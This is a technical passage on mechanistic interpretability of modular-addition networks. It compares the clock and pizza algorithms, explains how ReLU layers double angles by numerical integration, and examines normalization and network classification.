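| Circle left in Model A | Variance explained by the clock formula | Variance explained by the pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| k = 17 | 75.41% | 99.18% |
| k = 3 | 75.62% | 99.18% |
| k = 44 | 75.38% | 99.28% |

Model A's 75% score on the clock formula is no evidence that it uses the clock algorithm at all. The two formulas share the term cos w(a+b−c), so a network that computed the pizza formula perfectly would still score about 80% on the clock formula, slightly more than Model A.

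In another network trained by Zhong and colleagues, the right answer's logit depends on the distance between the two points on the circle, not on the difference between the numbers. This network has separate embeddings for the first and second tokens, so it could have learned two unrelated circles, but the circles in such networks often line up. In this one, which runs the pizza algorithm, they line up with a slight rotation, and on one circle the point for 6 as the first number coincides with the point for 3 as the second. The right answer's logit on that circle is close to its maximum for 6 + 3, as the pizza formula predicts once the rotation is included. A rule based on a − b would put the maximum at equal numbers.

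The evidence for the pizza algorithm is weaker for a whole network than for a single circle. Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the complete logits of their own constant-attention network, and the clock formula explained 98% of the variance, against 86% for the pizza formula. They then used the identity ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2 to separate out the part of the logits that comes from absolute values. The pizza formula fitted that part better, explaining 99% of the variance against 85% for the clock formula. The network does fold the result, but smaller components of the same neurons offset most of the reduction from the pizza formula's extra factor. A good fit between the clock formula and the complete logits is therefore poor evidence that a network uses the clock algorithm.

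The evidence that Model B is a clock is also incomplete. When only one circle is left, the model's logits vary with a + b, which the clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the first two steps are almost free of noise and that the final scoring becomes inaccurate without the other circles. *On the geometry and topology of representations* re-examines a network that they released as a clock and finds that its neurons respond most strongly when a and b are close together, as neurons in a pizza network do.

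### The two algorithms side by side

| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | a and b on a circle | a and b on a circle |
| Operation on the two points | multiply coordinates of one by coordinates of the other | average, then take absolute values |
| Resulting point | angle w(a+b), distance 1 from the centre | angle close to w(a+b), distance about \|cos(w(a−b)/2)\| |
| Readout | dot product with (cos wc, sin wc) | dot product with (cos wc, sin wc) |
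| Scores of 1, 12 and 2 for 10 + 3 | 1, 0.866, 0.866 | 0.206, 0.183, 0.174 |

Zhong and colleagues say the key difference between the algorithms is the nonlinearity each requires. The clock has to multiply its inputs, while the pizza needs only absolute values, which a ReLU layer can easily compute. The difference is smaller in practice, because ReLU neurons supplied the products for most of the circles in Nanda and colleagues' clock, and folding by squares produces the same products.

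Clocks and pizzas differ more clearly in how they handle pairs with the same sum. A clock maps 12 + 1 and 10 + 3 to the same point, so the rest of the network cannot treat them differently. In a pizza, the two pairs lie in the same direction but at different distances from the centre, so the right answer's score on that circle is nearly four times as high for 12 + 1 as for 10 + 3.

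## How a layer of ReLU neurons doubles an angle

The pizza algorithm needs only eight ReLU neurons per circle, but trained networks use hundreds in all, with many different phases. Zhong and colleagues ran such a layer on every pair of inputs and showed that it doubles the angle of the average, but this does not explain how the neurons combine to produce that result. Yip and colleagues explained this for their own constant-attention transformer, whose 512 neurons use the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. In their account, the sum over neurons approximates an integral over phases, much as a row of narrow rectangles approximates the area under a curve.

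### What one neuron contributes

By the identities for the average, a neuron that reads one circle with phase φ has the pre-activation

cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2 − φ),

apart from a constant multiple. ReLU removes the negative part. The neuron then adds what is left to the logit of every candidate answer c, multiplied by an output weight for that candidate. Yip and colleagues found that a neuron's output weights also follow a wave over the candidates, and that this wave almost always has the same frequency as the neuron's input. For most neurons, one frequency explains more than 98% of the variance in the output weights. The neurons therefore fall into four groups, one for each circle.

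The phase of the output wave is almost exactly twice the neuron's input phase. For the neurons of frequency 12, the line "output phase equals twice input phase" fits with an R² above 0.99.

The 12-hour dial shows why doubling is the right rule. A neuron with a phase of 15° responds most strongly when the average lies at 15°. Averages in that direction come from pairs that add up to 1 on the dial, such as 10 and 3. The number 1 is at 30°, so the neuron's output weights should peak there, at twice its phase.

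### Why the sum is accurate when single neurons are not

A single neuron does not reliably indicate the answer. The neuron with a phase of 15° is active whenever the average lies within 90° of 15°, and it always pushes the output toward the answer 1, even when another answer is correct. These errors cancel only in the sum over neurons with many different phases.

To see how, write θ for the angle w(a+b)/2 and ignore the factor cos(w(a−b)/2) for now. A rectified cosine is a sum of a constant and simple waves, called harmonics:

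ReLU(cos u) = 1/π + ½ cos u + (2/3π) cos 2u − (2/15π) cos 4u + …

Here u is θ − φ, the angle between the average and the neuron's phase. The output weight, cos(wc − 2φ), goes through two full cycles as φ goes once round the circle. When two waves with different numbers of cycles are multiplied together, their product averages to zero over a full turn. Only the second harmonic has two cycles, so only the second harmonic survives, and the integral over all phases is

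∫ ReLU(cos(θ − φ)) cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(2θ − wc) = (2/3) cos w(a+b−c).

The first harmonic is the largest of the waves and carries the undoubled angle, so it has to be removed. Pairs of neurons whose phases are 180° apart cancel it. The neurons in a pair have opposite pre-activations, z and −z, but the same output weights, because doubling 180° gives a full turn. Together they contribute ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|, which is one of the pizza algorithm's absolute values, and each fold uses two such pairs.

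The neglected factor cos(w(a−b)/2) multiplies the whole sum by the factor's absolute value. If the factor is negative, the active and inactive neurons in each opposite pair swap roles without changing the sum, so the result is the pizza formula.

A finite set of neurons samples the integral at only some phases. For 10 + 3 on the dial, the average points at 15° and the doubled angle should be 30°. With eight neurons at phases 45° apart, starting at 0°, only the four at 315°, 0°, 45° and 90° are active, with values 0.5, 0.966, 0.866 and 0.259. Their output waves peak at 270°, 0°, 90° and 180°. Adding four arrows with those lengths and directions gives the point (0.707, 0.366), at an angle of 27.4°. The two folds gave the same angle for this sum, because eight evenly spaced neurons are equivalent to those two folds. With twelve neurons, six are active and the angle is exactly 30°. It is exact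 partly because 15° lies midway between two of the phases, but the error with twelve neurons is below 1° for every input angle.

The length of the resulting arrow and the right answer's score also vary a little with the direction of the average. The table shows the range of that score, scaled so that the exact integral would give 1 in every direction.

| Evenly spaced neurons | Lowest score | Highest score |
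|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00 | 2.36 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| 12 | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 0.99 | 1.02 |

Four neurons fail because their doubled phases are all 0° or 180°, so they cannot represent the second coordinate. With eight or more, the error is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of neurons.

The harmonics also explain what happened when He and colleagues replaced the activation function of a trained network. The network stayed accurate with the square function but not with the identity function or the cube, because the square of a cosine contains a second harmonic, whereas a plain cosine and its cube do not. The exponential function also kept accuracy at 100%. It is not symmetric, but its power series includes even powers, which produce the second harmonic.

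### How closely a trained network follows the integral

In a trained network the phases are not evenly spaced. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases have a mean of 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 neurons, and a standard deviation of 0.049. Gaps between randomly scattered phases would also have a standard deviation close to their mean, so the spacing is hardly more regular than random spacing.

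Yip and colleagues measured how far the network's weighted sum departs from the integral. They again split ReLU into a linear half and an absolute-value half, and tested only the absolute-value half because the linear half integrates to zero. The error is between 3% and 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. If all neurons had equal weights, 116 random phases would typically give an error of about 30%. The sizes of the weights must therefore make up for much of the irregular spacing between phases, presumably because neurons next to wide gaps have larger weights.

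These errors were calculated by trying every value of a + b, which the account was meant to make unnecessary. Yip and colleagues therefore also derived a bound on the error that doesn't require trying any inputs. They order the neurons of one frequency by phase and give each a rectangle, whose width comes from the size of the neuron's weights and whose height is the value of the curve at the neuron's phase. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, whatever a, b and c are, so at a distance d from the neuron's phase, the curve and the top of the rectangle differ by at most 2d. Adding up these differences, plus an allowance for output phases that are not exactly double, bounds the error for all inputs at once. The computation grows in proportion to the number of neurons, rather than the number of neurons times the number of input pairs.

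| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Guaranteed bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

All figures are fractions of the integral's average size, so a bound of 1 would be no better than guessing that the integral is zero. The bounds are below 1, so the integral account captures something about the weights that holds for every input. But the bounds are 10 to 20 times as large as the measured errors.

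Much of the bound's looseness comes from treating the curve as always at its steepest and always moving away from the rectangle. The curve is often flatter, and overestimates in some places offset underestimates in others. The rectangles are also laid end to end, so they drift away from their corresponding phases, and the bound includes this drift as extra error. Centring each rectangle on its own phase would avoid the drift but leave overlaps and gaps, whose errors partly cancel between neighbouring regions. Yip and colleagues don't know how to compute that cancellation efficiently, and they take the looseness as a sign that they don't completely understand the integration.

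The bound also covers only the doubling step, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the network's answers. It leaves out the linear half of ReLU, the neurons' biases, the vector that bypasses the MLP, and the smaller waves at other frequencies in each neuron's input. Some of these affect the logits noticeably, especially when the average is close to the centre of the disc.

### How often training produces this pattern

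Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with different random seeds. In 100 of them, each neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights, excluding neurons whose largest component was a constant. Another 27 networks had fewer than ten mismatched neurons out of 512, and the remaining 24 had ten or more.

They ran the other tests only on the 100 networks without mismatches:

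- In 78 networks, output phases matched doubled input phases with an R² above 0.9 at every key frequency.
- In 54 networks, the gaps between phases had a standard deviation smaller than their mean. This is a weak test, because random phases would land close to the dividing line.
- The 100 networks had 358 circles between them. For 295 of these (82%), all the measured integration errors were below 0.1, on a scale where the integral's average size is 0.85. The median bound for these circles was 0.40.

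Yip and colleagues conclude that most trained networks integrate numerically, which is fair for the 100 networks they selected. But only 78 of the original 151, or 52%, passed both the frequency test and the phase test. The networks that narrowly failed may well work in the same way, with a few neurons that don't fit the pattern. For the other 24 networks, and for the 18% of circles with larger errors, no one has shown what the MLP does instead.

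He and colleagues later confirmed the pattern in their ReLU network with a modulus of 23. Its output phases are double its input phases, and within each frequency the phases spread almost uniformly round the circle. They also worked out how much uniformity is needed. For a neuron that squares its input, the contribution to the logit of c is proportional to

cos²(w(a−b)/2) [cos w(a+b−c) + 2 cos(wc − 2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c) − 4φ)].

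The network needs the first term in the brackets. The other two depend on φ, and they cancel in the sum if the doubled phases and the quadrupled phases each balance out around the circle. Three squaring neurons at 0°, 60° and 120° meet both conditions exactly. ReLU neurons also produce higher harmonics, so any finite number of them leaves some error.

In the same analysis, He and colleagues offer a reason for the doubling. They studied squaring neurons that start with small weights and random phases, and proved that gradient descent, in an idealized continuous form, turns a neuron's phases until the output phase is twice the input phase. The weights grow fastest once the phases are aligned, and input phases that start out uniformly distributed stay that way. The proof assumes that each neuron begins with a single frequency. In a further analysis, they find that when a neuron begins with several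 frequencies, one that starts out larger and better aligned comes to dominate. ReLU neurons do not always end up with a dominant frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) constructs one that becomes permanently inactive during training while its weights are still spread equally over all frequencies.

### Networks that read the two numbers separately

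Doubling is a special case of a more general rule. In a network with separate input weights for a and b, a neuron can have a different phase for each number, and its pre-activation is then

cos(wa − φ₁) + cos(wb − φ₂) = 2 cos((w(a−b) − φ₁ + φ₂)/2) cos((w(a+b) − φ₁ − φ₂)/2).

The second factor on the right has the phase (φ₁ + φ₂)/2, so the output phase should be φ₁ + φ₂. The forum post *Interpreting Modular Addition in MLPs* explains this intuitively with a neuron that responds when a is about 1 and b is about 2, both modulo 5. That neuron should favour answers that are about 3 modulo 5. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that squaring neurons with separate input weights learn this rule under similar idealized conditions.

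If φ₁ and φ₂ are independent and uniformly random, the first factor no longer singles out particular values of a − b, because it peaks at a different difference for each neuron. Its absolute value averages to 2/π. The remaining average over φ₁ + φ₂ is the integral from before, and a neuron's expected contribution is (4/3π²) cos w(a+b−c), or about 0.135 for the right answer. This is the calculation behind the proof in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* that a wide enough ReLU layer of this kind adds correctly. For a given pair of numbers, the proof limits the probability of a wrong answer with D neurons to

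2p exp(−DΔ²/72), where Δ = (4/3π²)(1 − cos(2π/p)).

This guarantee is much looser than that of Yip and colleagues. At p = 113 it becomes informative only when the layer has about nine billion neurons, whereas the trained networks in the same paper have 2,000. The proof has to cover the case where every neuron has the same frequency and the nearest wrong answer scores almost as high as the right one. With frequencies spread over the whole range, a few hundred neurons are enough. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) built such networks for a modulus of 97, using 512 ReLU neurons with random phases, and they got 99.99% of sums right.

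Swaroop also trained ReLU networks with 256 neurons on the same task. About nine in ten neurons had strongly periodic weights, and among these the output phase matched φ₁ + φ₂ with a correlation of 0.9986. The rule held even for networks trained with 30% of their labels wrong, which got only 0.4% of new sums right. When Swaroop kept the frequencies and phases of those networks but replaced the weights with ideal waves, accuracy rose to 95.8%. The phases therefore contain nearly everything needed for addition, but this doesn't show that the original networks were adding, since their weights gave wrong answers.

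Tanh, an S-shaped activation function, has no even powers in its expansion, so by the argument from harmonics, networks that use it should not be able to produce the angle w(a+b). *Probability-Signature Dynamics* reports poor generalization with tanh, but Swaroop's tanh networks reached 99.6% accuracy, and their output phases equal φ₁ + φ₂ either exactly or with an extra half turn. Biases are a likely explanation. A bias shifts the neuron's input to a curved part of the function, where even powers reappear with a sign that depends on the sign of the bias. A negative sign would add a half turn to the output phase.

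The input weights in Swaroop's ReLU networks were not cosines. They were close to square waves, with one positive value for half of each cycle, one negative value for the other half, and little in between. To find out whether this shape helps, Swaroop built networks with random phases, cosine output weights and either kind of input weight:

| Neurons | ReLU, cosine inputs | ReLU, square-wave inputs | Squaring, cosine inputs | Squaring, square-wave inputs |
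|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 36.5% | 44.5% | 95.6% | 80.2% |
| 128 | 74.8% | 79.7% | 99.97% | 98.6% |
| 256 | 97.9% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |

Square waves slightly help ReLU networks and hurt squaring networks, which fits the training results, where square waves appeared only with ReLU. The pattern may not carry over to transformers. An ideal square wave has 81% of its variance at its main frequency, while most neurons in Yip and colleagues' transformer have over 96%, so their inputs are much closer to cosines. The difference may arise because Swaroop's neurons have a free weight for every number, whereas neurons in a transformer receive the numbers through a shared embedding.

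With ideal square-wave weights, a neuron is active only when a and b are both in the positive halves of their cycles, and its activation is then always the same. Yip, Agrawal and Gross argued in an early version of their work, *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration* (2024), that neurons are more than on-off switches that test for features, because many neurons together can produce a continuous quantity. Each of Swaroop's neurons is close to being such a switch, yet the expected sum of their outputs is a smooth cosine of w(a+b−c).

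## What happens when the averaged vector is short, and how networks compensate

Doubling the angle of the average gives the right direction for almost every pair, but the strength of the result depends on the average's distance from the centre. On the 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs average to the centre even though their sums are 8 and 10. At the centre both folds give zero, so every candidate answer scores zero and the circle contains no information about the sum.

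When the modulus is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite on the circle, but some pairs come close. With p = 59, the worst pairs are 29 steps apart, and their average is 0.027 from the centre. The pizza formula still gives the right answer the highest score, but its lead over the next-highest answer is only 0.00015, compared with 0.006 when the two numbers are equal. Errors in the folds shrink along with the average, because ReLU's output scales with its input. The neurons' biases and the vector that bypasses the MLP do not shrink, so even a small contribution from them can change the answer.

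Networks that receive the two embeddings side by side don't have this weakness, because the vector (cos wa, sin wa, cos wb, sin wb) always has length √2. *On the geometry and topology of representations* reports that such networks have no points near zero and that their logits form a nearly true circle. In networks that add the embeddings, the logits spread over a ring with a varying radius.

### Several circles with different weak pairs

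A pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not nearly opposite on another. Under the pizza formula, the right answer's score on each circle is the average's distance from the centre, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. The table shows this score for the three main frequencies of Model A, the constant-attention network.

| Difference between a and b | k = 17 | k = 3 | k = 44 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
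| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.09 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.90 |

With equal weights, no difference gives a sum below 0.90. For numbers 26 apart, the right answer now leads by 0.07, about 500 times its lead on the first circle alone. He and colleagues call this way of combining frequencies majority voting.

Zhong and colleagues measured the effect by isolating circles in the embedding, as before. With one circle, Model A gets 32.8% of all pairs right. With the first six principal components, which hold three circles, it gets 91.4%. One circle does badly partly because of short averages and partly because its margins are small even when the two numbers are equal. Model B, the network with ordinary attention, gets every pair right with three circles, so Model A's remaining errors probably come from short averages.

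### Accompanying circles at double the frequency

Model A's embedding also contains three weaker circles, each with twice the frequency of one of the main three. Zhong and colleagues call them accompanying pizzas. Doubling the frequency brings opposite numbers together. On the dial, 1 moves to 60° and 7 moves to 420°, which is also 60°, so the average is as long as it can be. In general, the average of the two doubled points is

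cos w(a−b) · (cos w(a+b), sin w(a+b)).

The average is already at the angle of the sum, or directly opposite it, so the network doesn't need to fold anything. For opposite numbers cos w(a−b) is −1, so the network has to reverse the sign, and the score for candidate c is

−cos w(a−b) cos w(a+b−c).

For 1 and 7, the average at 60° becomes 240°, the position of 8. For 2 and 8, the average at 120° becomes 300°, the position of 10.

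This is consistent with the earlier result that a linear map can't add two angles, because the score can also be written as −½ cos w(2a−c) − ½ cos w(2b−c), where each number contributes separately. The number 1 raises the score of 8 because 1 and its opposite add up to 8, whatever the second number is. The accompanying circle therefore gives the right answer only when the two numbers are more than a quarter-turn apart on the main circle. When they are closer, it lowers the right answer's score.

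When Zhong and colleagues isolated each accompanying circle in Model A, this formula explained about 97% of the variance in the resulting logits. The three accompanying circles alone give 16.7% accuracy, compared with 99.7% for the three main circles. The low accuracy is expected because, under the formula, all three accompanying circles favour the right answer for only 12 of the 59 possible differences, or 20% of pairs.

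Removing the accompanying circles from the trained network is a better test of their importance, and it lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. Accuracy was lower under circle isolation (91.4%), perhaps because isolation also deletes smaller components of the embedding. The accompanying circles matter more during training. In a constant-attention network after 600 passes through the data, removing a similar circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that accompanying circles form early to help with near-opposite pairs and that weight decay later shrinks them.

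The network doesn't keep the doubled circle as a fourth full pizza, because that would do little to separate the right answer from the closest wrong ones. A wrong answer one step away on the main circle is two steps away on the doubled one, so with p = 59 it scores 0.994 on the main circle and 0.977 on the doubled one. McCracken and colleagues found evidence that networks tend not to learn a frequency together with its double. Across 100,000 random seeds with a modulus of 91, networks that had learned frequency 2 were less likely to have learned frequencies 1 and 4.

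### A doubled wave inside the same neurons

The doubled frequency also appears inside the neurons that fold. Yip and colleagues use this to explain why the clock formula fits the complete logits of their constant-attention network better than the pizza formula does, even though the neurons fold.

Besides the wave of its main frequency, each neuron's pre-activation contains weaker waves. The strongest of these almost always has twice the main frequency. For neurons of frequency 12 it has frequency 24, and for neurons of frequency 22 it has frequency 15, because 44 and 15 add up to 59 and give the same cosine. If the main wave has phase φ, the doubled wave has a phase of about 2φ + 180°. It therefore adds a multiple of

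−cos w(a−b) cos(w(a+b) − 2φ)

to the pre-activation. The neuron's output weight for candidate c is still cos(wc − 2φ).

To find what this wave contributes to the logits, split ReLU into its linear half z/2 and its absolute-value half |z|/2, and integrate over all phases φ. In the linear half, the wave and the output weight both go through two cycles as φ goes once round the circle. The integral of cos(w(a+b) − 2φ) cos(wc − 2φ) over a full turn is π cos w(a+b−c), so the linear half contributes

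−(π/2) cos w(a−b) cos w(a+b−c).

The absolute-value half contributes nothing, because |cos(w(a+b) − 2φ)| contains only a constant and waves with four or more cycles, all of which average out against the output weight. For the main wave it is the other way round. (An appendix to the paper prints the integrals for the two halves of the main wave in the wrong order.)

This calculation treats the two waves separately, although a real neuron applies one ReLU to their sum. The linear half is the same either way. Yip and colleagues also work out the combined case and find that the result is still cos w(a+b−c), multiplied by a factor that depends only on a − b.

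Apart from its constant, the doubled wave's contribution is the same as the accompanying circle's formula. It is positive for the right answer when the numbers are nearly opposite, and negative when they are close together. For one of the network's frequencies, Yip and colleagues report coefficients of 11.2 for the main term and −3.3 for cos w(a−b), a ratio of about 0.3. On the dial, that ratio gives the right answer these scores:

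| Steps between a and b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main term | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Doubled wave | −0.30 | −0.26 | −0.15 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.30 |

The total is almost constant for numbers up to three steps apart and never reaches zero. The complete logits therefore look like those of the clock algorithm, where the total would be constant at every distance. The size of the effect also roughly matches the measurements, in which the clock formula explains 98% of the variance in the logits and the pizza formula 86%. If every circle had a ratio of 0.3, these figures would be 97% and 91%. With a ratio of 0.37, they would be 98.5% and 86%.

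The doubled wave can have this much influence and still be hard to notice in the neurons. The constant in its integral is π/2, compared with 2/3 for the main wave. A doubled wave with an eighth of the main wave's amplitude therefore contributes about 0.3 times as much to the logits, but has less than 2% of its variance. A researcher who described each neuron by its main frequency would capture nearly all the variance in most pre-activations and still predict the wrong pattern in the logits.

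Yip and colleagues say the network would still get its answers right with the absolute-value part alone, without the correction. This agrees with Zhong and colleagues' finding that removing the accompanying circles reduced accuracy only slightly. The correction makes the network more confident about near-opposite pairs, which lowers the training loss even where the answer was already right.

The pattern is common in networks with 512 neurons, the size Yip and colleagues used. In the networks they trained with other random seeds, the second-strongest wave had twice the main frequency in about 84% of neurons. The pattern may matter less in larger networks. McCracken and colleagues trained networks with 512 to 16,384 neurons and found that secondary frequencies of any kind were rarer in wider networks.

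### What normalization does to length

The rescaling step in most transformers is called layer normalization. Zhong and colleagues left it out of their networks, so a short average is still short when it reaches the neurons. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) divides the operation into two steps. The first subtracts the mean of the entries from every entry, which removes the vector's component along the direction in which all entries are equal. The second divides the result by the standard deviation, which gives the vector a length of exactly √d, where d is the number of dimensions.

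Many newer models use RMSNorm, a variant that skips the subtraction. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) shows that RMSNorm rescales each vector to lie on a sphere of radius √d, which preserves its direction and therefore the angles between vectors. The subtraction in ordinary layer normalization also seems to make little difference in practice. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) cites evidence that the residual streams of trained models are already nearly at right angles to the direction the subtraction removes.

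After either kind of normalization, the model multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) argues that the network can therefore still adjust magnitude. But these multipliers are the same for every input, so they can't restore a difference in length between two inputs. That difference survives only in the residual stream, because most current models normalize a copy of the vector and leave the original unchanged.

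Rescaling vectors to a fixed length affects a curve differently depending on where it lies relative to zero. A circle centred on zero keeps its shape. Points along a ray from zero become a single point, so a number stored only as a length is lost if the vector contains nothing else. A straight line that misses zero becomes an arc, with distant points crowded at its ends. A helix (cos wa, sin wa, ca) winds towards the poles of the sphere. Where ca = 3, its circle has shrunk to about a third of its original radius, which makes neighbouring values harder to tell apart.

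Normalization would solve only part of the pizza algorithm's problem. Real vectors contain many features at once, and normalization divides all of them by the same number, so it removes differences in total length but preserves the features' relative lengths. If a network normalized a vector that contained only Model A's three averages, the total length would no longer fall to 36% of its equal-number value when the numbers are 26 apart. But the average on the circle with k = 17 would still be only 5% as long as the one on the circle with k = 3. A vector very close to zero would also stay short, because implementations add a small constant to the divisor. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) includes this constant in its formula, and the constant makes every normalized vector slightly shorter than the full length.

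Because normalization divides the whole vector by one number, changing the length of one feature alters the strength of all the others. The language model GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, and these positional vectors lie along a helix. If their lengths varied a lot, the same word would reach the first layer with a different strength at different positions. For example, if a token vector of length 3 is at right angles to a positional vector of length 4, their sum has length 5, and scaling the sum to length 1 shrinks the token's component to 0.6. With a positional vector of length 8, the token's component would shrink to 0.35.

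*Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* (Gibson, 2025) plots the lengths of the positional vectors in the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2. The lengths vary only moderately after the first 100 or so positions. The token embeddings are also nearly at right angles to the positional vectors, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.15. The divisor is therefore close to √(|token|² + C²) for some constant C, and hardly depends on the position. Gibson expects the same pressure towards constant length on any positional information that a model builds for itself, such as a count of sentences. Keeping the divisor nearly independent of position would be a good reason for a model to keep a curve at a fixed distance from zero, but Gibson did not test whether this is why GPT-2's positional vectors have nearly constant length.

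## Do trained networks really divide into clocks and pizzas?

Zhong and colleagues presented the clock and the pizza as two algorithms, with a network learning one or the other depending on its architecture. Their result looked like a counterexample to the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar internal mechanisms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue instead, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, that networks with ordinary attention and networks with constant attention run the same algorithm, and that the textbook clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

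### Two measures for sorting networks

To classify many networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two measures. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how the two embeddings influence a logit. For numbers a and b and a candidate answer c, the gradient of c's logit with respect to a's embedding is the direction in which a small change to that embedding raises the logit fastest. The gradient with respect to b's embedding is defined in the same way. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine similarity between the two gradients, averaged over a random sample of 100 combinations of a, b and c.

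A pizza's output depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so its gradients with respect to them are equal. Model A, the pizza, has a gradient symmetricity of 99.37%, and Model B, the clock, has 33.36%. An exact clock would score zero. In the clock formula, the gradient for a's point is at angle w(c−b) and the gradient for b's point is at angle w(c−a), so their cosine similarity is cos w(a−b), which averages to zero over all pairs. Model B is therefore far from a pizza on this measure, but it does not match the clock formula either.

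Distance irrelevance measures how little the right answer's logit depends on the difference between the two inputs, a and b. Zhong and colleagues take the standard deviation of this logit among pairs with the same a − b, average it over all differences, and divide by the standard deviation over all pairs. The result is 0 if the difference alone determines the logit, and close to 1 if the difference has no effect on it. Model A scores 0.17 and Model B scores 0.85. A score of q means that the difference accounts for at most 1 − q² of the logit's variance, which is 97% for Model A and 28% for Model B.

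If a network followed the clock formula exactly, the right answer's logit would never vary, and distance irrelevance would be zero divided by zero. The measure therefore describes the pattern in whatever variation a network has, however small. Zhong and colleagues nevertheless treat it as the deciding evidence for a pizza. They use gradient symmetricity to rule out a clock, since multiplying the two inputs should give them different gradients.

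### From constant to ordinary attention

To find where one algorithm gives way to the other, Zhong and colleagues blended the two kinds of attention. If M is a head's matrix of attention weights and J is a matrix of ones, the blended head uses

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J.

They call α the attention rate. At α = 1 the network has ordinary attention, as in Model B, and at α = 0 it has constant attention, as in Model A. (Yip and colleagues state the convention the other way round, with 0 for ordinary attention and 1 for constant attention, so readers who compare the two papers have to reverse one of the scales.)

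Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with attention rates drawn at random between 0 and 1, first with a residual stream of 128 dimensions and then with widths from 32 to 512. Among the networks with circular embeddings, those with low attention rates were mostly pizzas by the two measures, and those with high rates were mostly clocks. The change was fairly sharp and came at a higher attention rate in wider networks, with a nearly straight boundary on a plot of attention rate against width. Zhong and colleagues suggest that widening a network helps its linear layers more than its attention, because the linear layers then output longer vectors while each attention weight is still a single number.

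Their explanation implies that a wide enough network should learn a pizza even with ordinary attention. To check, they trained networks of width 1024 and, after several tries, obtained a pizza with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. In a network with ordinary attention that ended up as a clock, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then gradually faded.

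The division also leaves out most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained, because it covers only those with circular embeddings. Only 34.31% of the successful one-layer transformers had them, and the figures for two, three and four layers were 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08%. In other networks the embeddings formed lines or more complicated three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Their criterion for a circle is strict. The first four principal components of the embedding must together be at least 99.5% pure cosine waves, so a network that mixed two frequencies in one component would fail.

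### A disc, a torus or a circle

The case against the clock begins with the neurons' inputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues use the term simple neuron for a neuron with the pre-activation

cos(wa + φ_L) + cos(wb + φ_R).

This is the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, with the same frequency and no products. Their theorem about which coordinates a group of such neurons preserves also determines the shape of the group's pre-activations. When the two phases are unrelated, the group preserves all four coordinates of the two points, and its pre-activations trace a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, because a and b each set an angle independently. When every neuron has φ_L = φ_R, the group preserves only the vector sum of the two points, and its pre-activations fill a flat disc.

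The disc is a projection of the torus, since adding the two cosines and adding the two sines is a linear map from four dimensions to two. The projection loses information, because pairs of opposite numbers on the dial, such as 1 and 7, are separate points on the torus but all map to the centre of the disc.

In a textbook clock, the pre-activations would lie on a circle, with each pair of inputs at the angle of its sum, instead of forming either of these shapes. The theorem excludes this outcome only under the assumption that the neurons are simple, which already means that attention has supplied no products. Whether trained networks meet that assumption has to be measured.

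Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues first examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one as a clock and one as a pizza. In one group of neurons from each, with frequency 21 in the clock and 17 in the pizza, two principal components account for more than 99% of the variance. The points from the supposed clock fill a disc, whereas a clock's points would lie on a circle. This is stronger evidence against a clock than the variance is, because a circle also needs only two components.

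The 99% figure also limits how far the phases can differ. A simple neuron whose phases differ by δ has a fraction cos²(δ/2) of its variance in the plane of the disc and the remaining sin²(δ/2) outside it. If the differences scatter around zero, they can typically be no larger than about 11°, less than two steps on a circle of 59 numbers. If the phases are unrelated, half of the variance falls outside the plane on average, and each of the four components should account for 25%. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found this even split in a network that receives the embeddings side by side.

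They then trained 703 networks of each of four kinds, or 2,812 in all. (The main text can be read as giving 703 as the total, but two appendices make clear that it is the number per architecture.) Two kinds used attention, either constant or ordinary. The other two had no attention and either added the two embeddings or placed them side by side. For each neuron, they recorded the pair a, b that activated it most strongly. A neuron with equal phases responds most when a = b. When the embeddings were added, essentially all neurons peaked at a = b. With either kind of attention, most neurons peaked close to it, with somewhat more spread under ordinary attention. With side-by-side embeddings, the peaks were widely scattered.

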